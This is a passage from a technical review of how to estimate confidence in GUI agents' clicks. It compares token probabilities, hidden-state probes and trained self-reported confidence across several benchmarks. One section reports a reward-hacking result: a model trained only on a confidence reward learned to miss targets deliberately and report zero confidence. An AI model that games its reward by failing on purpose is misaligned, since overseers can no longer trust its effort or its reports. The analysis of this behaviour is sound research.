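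The result was weaker for other models. The best token-probability score was 0.804 for the 72-billion-parameter version of the same model and 0.780 for each of the two specialised agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B. Kumar and colleagues advise against using token probabilities as the main signal for specialised agents on the three harder test sets. Their comparison did not include place-value weights, so it does not show whether PACE would change that advice.

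The objection is strongest when comparing scores from different agents. Li and colleagues did this with six agents on 512 examples, each time carrying out the click with the highest PACE score. Accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 71.1% for always using the best single agent, a difference within statistical noise. Choosing by coordinate entropy gave 69.3%, which is worse than always using the best single agent. If the scores had meant the same thing for every agent, choosing among six proposed clicks should have helped more.

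A direct test would have one model locate the same targets in several number formats and compare the resulting scores. Neither group ran one.

### When place-value weights apply

PACE requires each digit to be a separate token and each digit position to correspond to a fixed distance on the screen. If either condition fails, Li and colleagues use equal weights instead. These still work when several digits share a token, but the score then measures uncertainty over groups of digits.

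Even where both conditions hold, PACE only ranks clicks and does not give the probability that a click is correct. For a three-digit position, its values run from about −2.3, when all digits are equally likely, to 0, when the model is certain of each digit. The same value can correspond to different accuracies for different agents or programs, so converting values to probabilities requires fitting them to labelled clicks. The ranking alone is enough to choose which clicks to withhold. Withholding the lowest-ranked half of EvoCUA-8B's clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro stopped 78.6% of the wrong ones.

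## Predicting errors from a model's internal activity

A model computes token probabilities last, and its intermediate results can contain information that the probabilities leave out. A probe uses those intermediate results to predict whether a click is correct. For computer-use agents, the evidence on probes covers single clicks on the four standard test sets. A related study of coding agents predicts whether whole tasks succeed.

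### What a hidden state is

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a hidden state for that token, a list of numbers that becomes the next layer's input. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, studied two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. A GUI agent also turns the screenshot into tokens, so the hidden states that produce a click can carry information about the screen, the instruction and the coordinate digits already written.

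The model computes its logits from the last layer's hidden state h. For each token v in the vocabulary, it multiplies the numbers in h by a list of weights u(v) and adds up the products:

z(v) = u(v) · h

Training sets these weights to predict the next token. A probe multiplies the same hidden state h by different weights, which researchers have fitted to examples of right and wrong clicks. Two clicks can have the same probabilities for all ten digits but different hidden states, so a probe may be able to tell right clicks from wrong ones even when their coordinate entropy is the same.

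### How to fit a probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent on instructions with annotated target boxes and save its clicks.
2. Label each click 1 if it lands in the box and 0 if it misses.
3. Store the hidden state behind each click.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state.
5. Apply the classifier to the hidden state of each new click and use its output as the confidence score.

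When trained on a few hundred clicks, each represented by thousands of numbers, even a linear classifier can usually fit random labels perfectly, so only its performance on clicks outside the training set shows whether it can predict errors.

Kumar and colleagues followed this procedure in ARGUS, which compares 27 scores on 16 combinations of test set and open-weight (publicly downloadable) model. For each instruction, they recorded the greedy click, five sampled clicks, three clicks from rephrased instructions and three from altered screenshots. For the probes, they averaged the last layer's hidden states over tokens.

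They then split each test set at random 50 times. Each time they fitted the probes on 20% of the clicks and measured AUROC on the other 80%, and they report the average AUROC. They fitted separate probes for each combination.

These training sets are small. A fifth of ScreenSpot-v2 is about 254 clicks, and POINTS-GUI-G-8B, which is right 95.5% of the time, gets only about 11 of them wrong. The 50 splits also reuse the same clicks, so the small spread between them understates how much the results could change on new clicks.

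### Logistic regression and a small neural network

The simplest probe is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers into a probability:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

A weighted sum of 1.4, for example, gives a probability of 0.80. To find the weights w and the constant b, the training program minimises the following loss over the labelled clicks, where pᵢ is the predicted probability for click i:

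loss = −Σᵢ [yᵢ × log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) × log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ × ‖w‖²

The last term is a common addition that penalises large weights, which helps when there are more weights than clicks.

Kumar and colleagues call their logistic regression a semantic entropy probe (SEP), a name first used for a different kind of probe. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy over the groups. They trained their probe to predict whether this entropy was high or low, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They called a probe trained on answers labeled right or wrong an "accuracy probe."

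Kumar and colleagues describe SEP only as logistic regression on the hidden state, but their results suggest they trained it on right and wrong clicks. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.505 and SEP has 0.883. A probe trained only to predict semantic entropy would be very unlikely to score so much higher than semantic entropy does.

SAPLMA, the method that Azaria and Mitchell introduced, replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. Its three hidden layers have 256, 128 and 64 units:

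a₁ = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), a₂ = ReLU(W₂a₁ + b₂), a₃ = ReLU(W₃a₂ + b₃)

P(correct) = σ(w · a₃ + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network learn relationships that a weighted sum cannot express. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, SAPLMA has about 1.09 million adjustable values, compared with 4,097 for logistic regression.

Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA to tell true sentences from false ones and tested it on topics left out of the training data. With Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 83% using the middle layer and 71% using the last. ARGUS uses only the last layer, so probes may be able to do better on clicks than ARGUS did.

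In ARGUS, the larger network, SAPLMA, does little better than logistic regression, with an average AUROC of 0.826 versus 0.824 across the 16 combinations. The weighted sum that logistic regression uses evidently captures most of the usable information.

### Distance from the correct clicks

Another approach measures how far a click's hidden state lies from those of correct clicks. Let μ be the average hidden state of the correct clicks and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, in its squared form, is:

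D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

A deviation counts for more in a direction in which correct clicks hardly vary. A large distance is supposed to indicate an error.

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance D₀ to a broader background distribution, which has its own average and covariance:

D_rel(h) = D(h) − D₀(h)

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) adapted this idea to models that summarise and translate text. For summarisation, they used a large collection of web pages as the background.

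A made-up hidden state with two numbers illustrates why the subtraction helps. The first number measures how unusual the screen is, and has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 whether or not the click is right. The second has a mean of 0 for correct clicks and 2 for wrong ones, with a variance of 1 within each group. The background here is all clicks. If half of them are wrong, the second number has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 over the background.

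| Click | Hidden state | Plain distance | Background distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unusual screen | (4, 0) | 16 | 16.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, ordinary screen | (0, 3) | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The plain distance makes the correct click look riskier because its screen is unusual. The unusual screen adds 16 to both terms of the relative distance, so its effect cancels out. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, and most of their variation probably reflects the program, the layout and the instruction rather than whether the click is correct.

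The problem is worse when hidden states form several clusters, because the Mahalanobis distance assumes only one. *Rainproof* (2022) calls this assumption the distance's main drawback and shows that the hidden states of translation models form several clusters. The hidden states for clicks in ScreenSpot-Pro's 23 programs may too, in which case the average correct click could lie between clusters and resemble none of them. There is also too little data to estimate the covariance matrix reliably, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes only about 87 correct clicks on a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro.

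Kumar and colleagues compared both distances on the same clicks. Each entry gives the AUROC of the plain distance, then that of the relative one:

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.506 → 0.781 | 0.386 → 0.859 | 0.476 → 0.762 | 0.435 → 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.463 → 0.681 | 0.464 → 0.861 | 0.476 → 0.804 | 0.456 → 0.818 |
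| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.552 → 0.735 | 0.485 → 0.861 | 0.486 → 0.863 | 0.447 → 0.818 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.463 → 0.765 | 0.579 → 0.854 | 0.581 → 0.820 | 0.455 → 0.781 |

The plain distance scores below chance in 12 of the 16 combinations. The relative distance scores higher in all 16, with an average AUROC of 0.803.

That is close to the average for logistic regression, perhaps because the two methods are mathematically related. If the correct clicks and the background have the same covariance matrix, the squared terms in h cancel, and the relative distance becomes a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. Ren and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the relative distance reduces to a logistic regression that separates the two groups.

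### How probes compare with other scores

ARGUS groups its scores by the information they use. Five use token probabilities, six measure how much sampled answers vary, and three combine the two, for example by multiplying the answer's log-probability by the share of samples that land within 50 pixels of the click. Three use attention to carry one token's uncertainty over to later tokens that depend on it. Five use hidden states, and three use the model's judgement of its answer. The other two measure how the click changes when the instruction or screenshot is altered.

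This table gives the AUROC of the best score in each group. A score based on hidden states came first in every combination except those in the last three rows.

| Model and test set | Token probabilities | Sampling | Combined | Attention | Hidden states | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.873 | 0.817 | 0.865 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.804 | 0.505 | 0.741 | 0.806 | 0.889 | 0.654 |
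| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.780 | 0.814 | 0.837 | 0.812 | 0.877 | 0.582 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.780 | 0.637 | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.881 | 0.620 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.703 | 0.676 | 0.738 | 0.715 | 0.843 | 0.535 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-G | 0.718 | 0.773 | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.863 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-Vision | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.801 | 0.812 | 0.815 | 0.704 |
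| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, UI-Vision | 0.770 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.818 | 0.598 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.715 | 0.808 | 0.842 | 0.771 | 0.762 | 0.601 |

Choosing each group's best score after seeing the results favours larger groups, but individual probes also do well. The SAPLMA probe averages 0.826 over all 16 combinations, compared with 0.747 for sequence probability, the token-probability score with the highest average.

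The advantage of hidden states depends heavily on the model. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B, they lead the next best group by about 0.1 on every test set. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, token probabilities trail them by only 0.01 and need no labelled clicks.

The two losses on UI-Vision are small, and the difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is within the variation between splits. The loss of 0.080 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-v2 is substantial. A shortage of wrong clicks to learn from does not explain it, because the probe had about 31, and POINTS-GUI-G-8B's probe did much better with about 11.

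Hidden states have a smaller advantage under the prediction rejection ratio, which here measures how well a method chooses which clicks to withhold, up to half of them. They rank first in 10 of the 16 combinations by this measure, compared with 13 by AUROC. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, sequence probability achieves 87.9% of the gain from a perfect ranking, and logistic regression achieves 86.1%.

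The exact edge of the target box matters little. Kumar and colleagues enlarged every box by 5 and then by 10 pixels, and the best score stayed the same in all 16 combinations. A more serious uncertainty is that a probe could get part of its AUROC by recognising the program instead of detecting a mistake in the particular click, since some programs are harder than others. A classifier given only the program's name would measure this effect, but ARGUS does not include one.

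### Probes and coordinate entropy

ARGUS does not include coordinate entropy. Kumar and colleagues compute their token-probability scores from the tokens of the greedy answer and do not mention using only the digits that give the position. Their results therefore show an advantage over scores for the whole response, which can be weaker than scores for the digits alone.

In ARGUS, the best hidden-state score on ScreenSpot-Pro beats the best token-probability score by 0.010 to 0.101, depending on the model. For the three main agents that Li and colleagues tested, computing entropy over only the digits changed AUROC by between −0.010 and +0.084. Changes of similar size in ARGUS could remove much of the hidden-state score's lead for some models and almost none of it for others.

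The surrounding text probably affects sequence probability less than it affects an average, because predictable brackets and commas hardly change a sum of log-probabilities. Uncertain wording around the position still changes the sum.

No study has yet compared probes and PACE directly. Li and colleagues compare PACE with 12 other scores, but none is a hidden-state probe, and no model appears in both the PACE study and the probe study on the same test set. On ScreenSpot-Pro, PACE's AUROC ranges from 0.785 to 0.900 across eight agents, and SAPLMA's ranges from 0.877 to 0.889 across four. These ranges do not show which method is better, because the agents differ and the main PACE results cover only clicks with three-digit coordinates.

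A fair comparison would also give both methods the same labelled clicks, because probes learn from labels, while PACE and the token-probability scores in ARGUS use none. A small classifier trained on those clicks, with the entropy of each digit as input, would show how much of a probe's advantage comes from the hidden state and how much from the labels.

### Internal activity and whole-task success

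Evidence from outside graphical interfaces also favours hidden states over token probabilities. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) studied agents that write Bash commands, SQL queries and Python code, and predicted whether the agent would complete the whole task rather than whether each action was right.

Their Action Representation Probe (ARP) takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each action and averages these states over the task. It then uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, to reduce the average to 64 numbers, and applies logistic regression to them. The researchers left out the final "submit" command so that the probe could not rely on it.

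Their other method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD), summarises in 28 numbers how the hidden state moves during the task. One ingredient is the change in direction between successive states:

d = 1 − (hₜ · hₜ₊₁) / (‖hₜ‖ × ‖hₜ₊₁‖)

They compared both methods with the average token probability and with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a logistic regression on 48 features of the token probabilities over the task. These are the AUROCs:

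| Agent's model and task | Average token probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
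| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

HTC is the most informative comparison because it also learns from labelled tasks. ARP beats HTC in eight of the nine settings, so ARP's advantage over token probabilities does not come from labels alone.

Scores that ranked tasks better were sometimes less well calibrated. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Bash, the average token probability ranked tasks no better than chance, yet its expected calibration error after recalibration was 0.006, compared with 0.042 for ARP. Its recalibrated values were close to a constant equal to the average success rate, which is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish successes from failures.

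These results are of little use for deciding when to stop an individual click. The ARP score that was tested is an average over all the actions in a task, so it is available only after the last one. The agents also work only with text, while a GUI agent's errors often come from misreading the screen.

### What a probe costs

Mammen and colleagues estimate that computing the score by applying ARP to a hidden state of 5,120 numbers takes fewer than 330,000 operations, or less than 0.05 milliseconds on a standard graphics processor.

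Getting the hidden state is harder, and users of the leading commercial models cannot get it. With open-weight models, fast serving software usually discards hidden states right after producing the next token. Mammen and colleagues had to run their recorded tasks through the model again, and a live system would need modified serving software to avoid this second run.

Training a probe also requires labelled clicks, though perhaps not many. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.888 when trained on a tenth of the test set (about 158 clicks) and 0.893 when trained on half (about 790). Qwen2.5-VL-72B gets more than half of its clicks wrong on this benchmark, so even a small sample contains many errors. For an agent with 92.7% accuracy, it would take about 1,370 labelled clicks to collect 100 errors.

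The original semantic entropy probe would need no labels, but training it would require several samples for each click. On question answering, Kossen and colleagues found that it also generalised better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness. However, sampling gives a weak signal for some GUI agents, and a probe trained to predict that signal would probably be weak too.

Each model needs its own probe, because the same position in the hidden state can mean something different in another model. Developers can reuse the screenshots and their annotated target boxes, but they have to run the new model on the screenshots, label its clicks and fit the probe again. The AUROCs in ARGUS are for probes trained and tested on clicks from the same model and the same collection of software.

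## Training an agent to report its confidence with each click

A probe needs access to hidden states and must be fitted again for every model. Developers who can train the agent can instead teach it to write a confidence value next to each click, which anyone who can read the agent's answer can use. Most of the evidence covers single clicks, though one phone agent also attaches scores to typing, scrolling and other steps.

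### HyperClick's output and rewards

Zhang, Fu and colleagues at the electronics company Xiaomi (*HyperClick*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer each instruction with a point and a confidence from 0 to 1, given to three decimals. The model writes the confidence after the coordinates, so it rates a position it has already written. Some results changed when the researchers later revised the paper.

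The revised version uses about 51,000 training examples from phones, websites and desktop programs. To find hard examples, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B and picked the instructions it got wrong. They gave it eight more attempts at each, with more randomness, and kept the correct answers. They also added an equal number of examples that the model had got right the first time, as a warm-up to teach it the output format. This selection affects how often the model succeeds during training, which in turn affects the confidence it learns to report.

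The main training stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. HyperClick's score has three parts:

R = R_format + R_correctness + R_confidence

The format reward is for an answer that the software can read. The correctness reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The confidence reward compares the stated confidence c with a target value C:

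R_confidence = 1 − (c − C)²

This is one minus a Brier score, except that C is not simply 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Inside the box, C follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve that peaks at the centre (μx, μy). Outside the box it is zero:

C = exp(−½ × [((x − μx) / σx)² + ((y − μy) / σy)²]) inside the box, and C = 0 outside

σx = α × width of the box, σy = α × height of the box, with α = 1/4 by default

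On a button 100 pixels wide, a click at the centre has a target of 1. A click 25 pixels to the right, halfway to the edge, has a target of 0.61, and a click at the edge has a target of 0.14.

### How the rewards change the model

HyperClick uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. For each screenshot and instruction, the model samples eight answers. GRPO then converts each answer's reward into an advantage, which measures how much better it is than the rest of the group:

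Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Let rᵢ be the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Training maximises the average over the group of:

min(rᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(rᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL

The clip function removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a factor of about 1 ± ε in one update. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference model, and its weight β is 0.04.

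An invented group of four answers, each with a format reward of 1, shows what this encourages:

| Click | Stated confidence | Target | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, at the centre | 0.90 | 1 | 2.99 | +0.97 |
| Hit, halfway to the edge | 0.90 | 0.61 | 2.91 | +0.87 |
| Miss | 0.10 | 0 | 1.99 | −0.38 |
| Miss | 0.90 | 0 | 1.19 | −1.46 |

The confident miss gets the most negative advantage, as intended. The cautious miss also gets a negative advantage, although its confidence was nearly perfect. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), a paper on text reasoning, notes that standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The update therefore makes the good "0.10" less likely along with the bad coordinates, and the model learns when to express doubt only from comparisons across many answers.

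### Where the improvement in calibration comes from

The revised paper reports the following expected calibration errors on ScreenSpot-Pro. The accuracies are from the first version, for which Zhang and colleagues reran the other models.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% (26.8% as first published) | 0.631 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 37.6% | 0.589 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 37.2% | 0.481 |
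| HyperClick-7B | 48.2% | 0.249 |

The baseline figures evidently describe verbalised confidence. The researchers asked each of the two UI-TARS models for a click and then, in a second message, for its confidence in the answer as a number from 0 to 1. The comparison is therefore between HyperClick's trained self-reports and untrained ones. It does not include token probabilities or probes, which Kumar and colleagues found ranked clicks much better than untrained self-reports.

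Part of the drop in ECE comes from hitting more targets. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average confidence was about 0.90, given its published accuracy of 26.8%. If it had kept that average while its accuracy rose to 48.2%, its ECE would have fallen to 0.417 without the model getting any better at judging its own clicks. Higher accuracy can account for 0.214 of the 0.382 drop, or 56%. With the rerun accuracy of 22.5%, the share is 67%. By the same calculation, accuracy can account for 47% of the ECE gap to UI-TARS-1.5 and 31% of the gap to UI-TARS-7B.

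The confidence reward contributes little to the higher accuracy. In the first version's tests on ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy was 47.7% without that reward and 48.2% with it, a difference of about eight clicks. A run with only the format reward reached 47.5%. Since the format reward contains no information about where to click, most of the rise from 26.8% must come from something else, perhaps the warm-up examples.

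An ECE of 0.249 is also high in absolute terms, since a constant confidence of 0.48 would bring it almost to zero at this accuracy. Unlike a constant, though, HyperClick's confidence helps decide which clicks to withhold. The first version of the paper gives the share of correct clicks among those whose confidence passes each threshold:

| Threshold | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | HyperClick-3B | HyperClick-7B |
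|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all clicks) | 22.5% | 37.6% | 37.2% | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| 0.5 | 24.9% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 70.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.75 | 24.9% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 76.0% | 64.6% |
| 0.9 | 24.8% | 37.4% | 37.5% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| 0.95 | 24.7% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |

Raising the threshold changes almost nothing for the untrained models, presumably because they give nearly every click a high confidence. HyperClick-7B's accuracy rises from 48.2% on all clicks to 78.7% on those that pass the strictest threshold, so at most 61% of its clicks passed. The model is still overconfident on these clicks, because its average confidence is at least 0.95 and more than a fifth of them miss.

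The stated value is also somewhat random. Zhang and colleagues held HyperClick's click fixed and sampled the confidence eight times. The average variance was about 0.02, which they consider stable. That is a standard deviation of about 0.14, so repeated ratings of one click could easily range from 0.6 to 0.85. Always taking the most likely token removes this scatter, but differences of a few hundredths between clicks probably mean little.

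### Why a confidence reward alone teaches deliberate misses

The revised paper includes a run without the correctness reward. The model in that run reached 2.1% accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 because it had learned to miss the target and report a confidence of zero.

With the confidence reward alone, a model's safest strategy is to miss deliberately and report zero confidence, which always earns 1. Suppose instead that the model tries to hit the target, has a probability p of succeeding, and reports p as its confidence. If, for simplicity, the target value C is 1 for any hit, its expected confidence reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.79 for p = 0.7. Adding the correctness reward raises the expected total to 1 + p², or 1.49 for the same p, while the deliberate miss still earns 1.

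The first version reported 48.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro for what appears to be the same combination of rewards. Perhaps the model never learned the strategy in that run. The later result is what we would expect given the incentive.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proved why the combined reward works when the target is plain correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), trains models that answer questions in text. With y = 1 for a correct answer and q for the stated confidence, the reward is:

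R = y − (q − y)²

If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward simplifies to:

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. The model therefore gains nothing by giving up accuracy for calibration.

A scoring rule that rewards true probabilities is called proper. Both the Brier score and the logarithmic score are proper, but the logarithmic score's penalty for a confident error has no limit, and Damani and colleagues warn that it can therefore encourage incorrect answers. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 under the logarithmic score, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Under the Brier score, the honest attempt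 has an expected reward of 0.09, which is better than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

### What the Gaussian target teaches

HyperClick's target departs from plain correctness in a way that affects what its confidence means. The best value for the model to report is the average target it can expect:

c = P(hit) × average target among hits

A model that is certain to click halfway between the button's centre and its edge should report a confidence of 0.61. If its clicks were spread evenly over the button, its average confidence should be 0.36. All of those clicks would be correct, so its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.64, the difference between its 100% accuracy and its average confidence.

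The width of the curve controls the size of this distortion. Zhang and colleagues tried four settings in the first version, and at α = 0 they replaced the curve with plain correctness:

| α | Target halfway to the edge | Target at the edge | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain correctness) | 1 | 1 | 47.7% |
| 1/2 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 48.0% |
| 1/4 (default) | 0.61 | 0.14 | 48.2% |
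| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 45.7% |

The first three accuracies differ by at most eight clicks out of 1,581, which is too few to show which is best. In the revised paper, plain correctness gave 92.7% on ScreenSpot-v2 and the standard HyperClick-7B gave 93.7%, a difference of about 13 clicks. The researchers give no ECE for the plain version, so the experiments do not show whether the Gaussian curve improves or harms calibration.

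Zhang and colleagues reply that they intend the value to rank reliable clicks above unreliable ones, not to serve as an absolute probability. The threshold results support them, since accuracy climbs steadily as the required confidence rises. But ECE is the wrong measure of success if ranking is the aim.

The Gaussian target can also distort the ranking of clicks by confidence. Suppose a model clicks near the left end of a wide search field, three quarters of the way from the centre to the edge, and has a 95% chance of hitting it. The expected target is 0.95 × 0.32, or about 0.31. Another click, on a small icon, has a 50% chance of hitting and an average target of 0.90 when it hits, so its expected target is 0.45. A perfectly trained HyperClick would rank the icon click first, although it is far more likely to miss.

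This kind of target can even favour the worse of two clicks. For example, leaving out the format reward, the expected total is 1.36 for a centred click with a 60% chance of hitting, and 1.41 for a click with a 50% chance that would land halfway to the edge. The less accurate click gets the higher total because its confidence target is smaller, which makes the confidence reward less variable. This cannot happen when the target is plain correctness, as the proof for that case shows.

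These examples are extreme and will be rare for models that learn to click the centre of elements. An off-centre click may also be a warning sign, because a model that slightly misjudges one element's position could miss the next element. But Kumar and colleagues note that real interfaces usually accept clicks a few pixels outside the visible element. A click just inside the edge therefore works as well as a centred one, which makes a target of 0.14 hard to justify.

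### Results with plain correctness as the target

The best evidence for training with plain correctness comes from text tasks. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs, and compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness. They also fitted other confidence scores to the model trained only for correctness. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

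| Confidence score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, self-report | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, answer's token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, self-report | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

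RLCR cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. Because accuracy hardly changed, the improvement must come from better confidence values, unlike much of HyperClick's gain over Qwen. On HotpotQA, the answer's token probability ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's self-reported confidence. The self-reported confidence ranked answers best on the other question sets, but its calibration error there was seven times as high as on HotpotQA.

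These results may not carry over to clicks. The linear probe ranked answers barely better than chance in these experiments, but probes were among the best confidence scores for clicks. RLCR's models also write out an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a number, while HyperClick gives its number immediately after the coordinates. The closest test on clicks would be to measure ECE and AUROC, as well as accuracy, for HyperClick's plain-correctness run. For agents that work in several steps, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also uses a proper scoring rule, but it labels every step by whether the whole attempt succeeded.

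### Learning confidence from a stronger model

HyperClick learns from annotated boxes, while *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets its confidence labels from a stronger model. The researchers ran the phone agent OS-Atlas-Pro-7B on real devices and had GPT-4o, using software that parses the screen layout, rate each proposed action from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 meant the action was correct. For any lower rating, the system carried out GPT-4o's action and continued, so one mistake did not end the attempt. After checking the data, the researchers fine-tuned the agent to write both the action and its score.

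During use, an operator sets a threshold, and the agent hands any step that scores below it to a person or a stronger model. With this help, OS-Kairos got 95.9% of steps right and completed 88.2% of tasks in the researchers' own test. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B completed 14.3% of tasks without help.

These figures measure the agent together with its helper, so they are weak evidence about the confidence score. In a separate pilot with 350 instructions, help from GPT-4o at every step raised task completion from 17% to 62% without any confidence score. A better test would compare requests for help triggered by the score with the same number of requests made at random steps. GPT-4o also produced the labels, so the agent will learn to be confident about any error that GPT-4o tends to overlook.

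### Training a decision instead of a score

Several recent systems train an agent to ask questions, refuse or check its work, but not to report its confidence as a number. The agent in *VeriOS* (2025) first classifies the situation on the screen. If it judges the situation untrustworthy, it can only ask the user a question. After the user replies, it must act and cannot ask again.

*LookAgain* (2026) trains a grounding model to inspect and correct its own click over up to six rounds. The model also learns to refuse when the target does not exist. The developers created these cases by painting over the target in ordinary screenshots. Refusals make up about 600 of the 70,000 examples in the supervised stage and 300 of the 20,000 in reinforcement learning.

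A yes-or-no decision is easy to act on, but the agent's developers set the balance between mistakes and interruptions during training. With a numerical score, an operator can set that balance for each kind of action, for example by requiring a confidence of 0.95 before a payment but only 0.6 before opening a menu.

The agent in *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) checks after acting whether the screen changed as expected. In the paper's robustness tests, a failed action leaves the screen unchanged, so the agent can try again. But a click on the wrong control can open another page, and checking afterwards is too late to prevent a mistaken deletion or payment.

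Confidence can also serve as a training signal for accuracy. The method in *Learning from Reliable Negatives* generates several clicks for an unlabelled screenshot, treats the one with the highest coordinate-token confidence as correct, and rewards clicks that land close to it. Because the chosen click is sometimes wrong, a second version ignores the positive rewards and learns only from the rejected clicks. Both versions train the model toward its own most confident answer. That could make its token probabilities less useful for detecting errors, so a developer who trains an agent this way should measure its calibration again.

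## Confidence when only the model's answers are visible

Only a model's developer can train it to report its confidence. Users of the leading commercial models send a screenshot and an instruction to the provider's server and get text back, so any confidence score has to come from that text. The main evidence on such scores is a 2026 test of three commercial models, which covers only single clicks.

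### What the providers return

Kumar and colleagues report that no leading provider shares hidden states, which rules out probes. They also report that OpenAI had withdrawn token probabilities for its reasoning models, Anthropic had never offered them, and Google had switched them off for Gemini 3.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4* describes an exception. GPT-5.4 returns token probabilities when its reasoning effort is "none", the default, but requesting them at any other setting causes an error. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported getting the probability of each token that GPT-5.4 chose. Requests for the probabilities of two or more alternatives failed at first, but one developer later found that a request for 20 worked.

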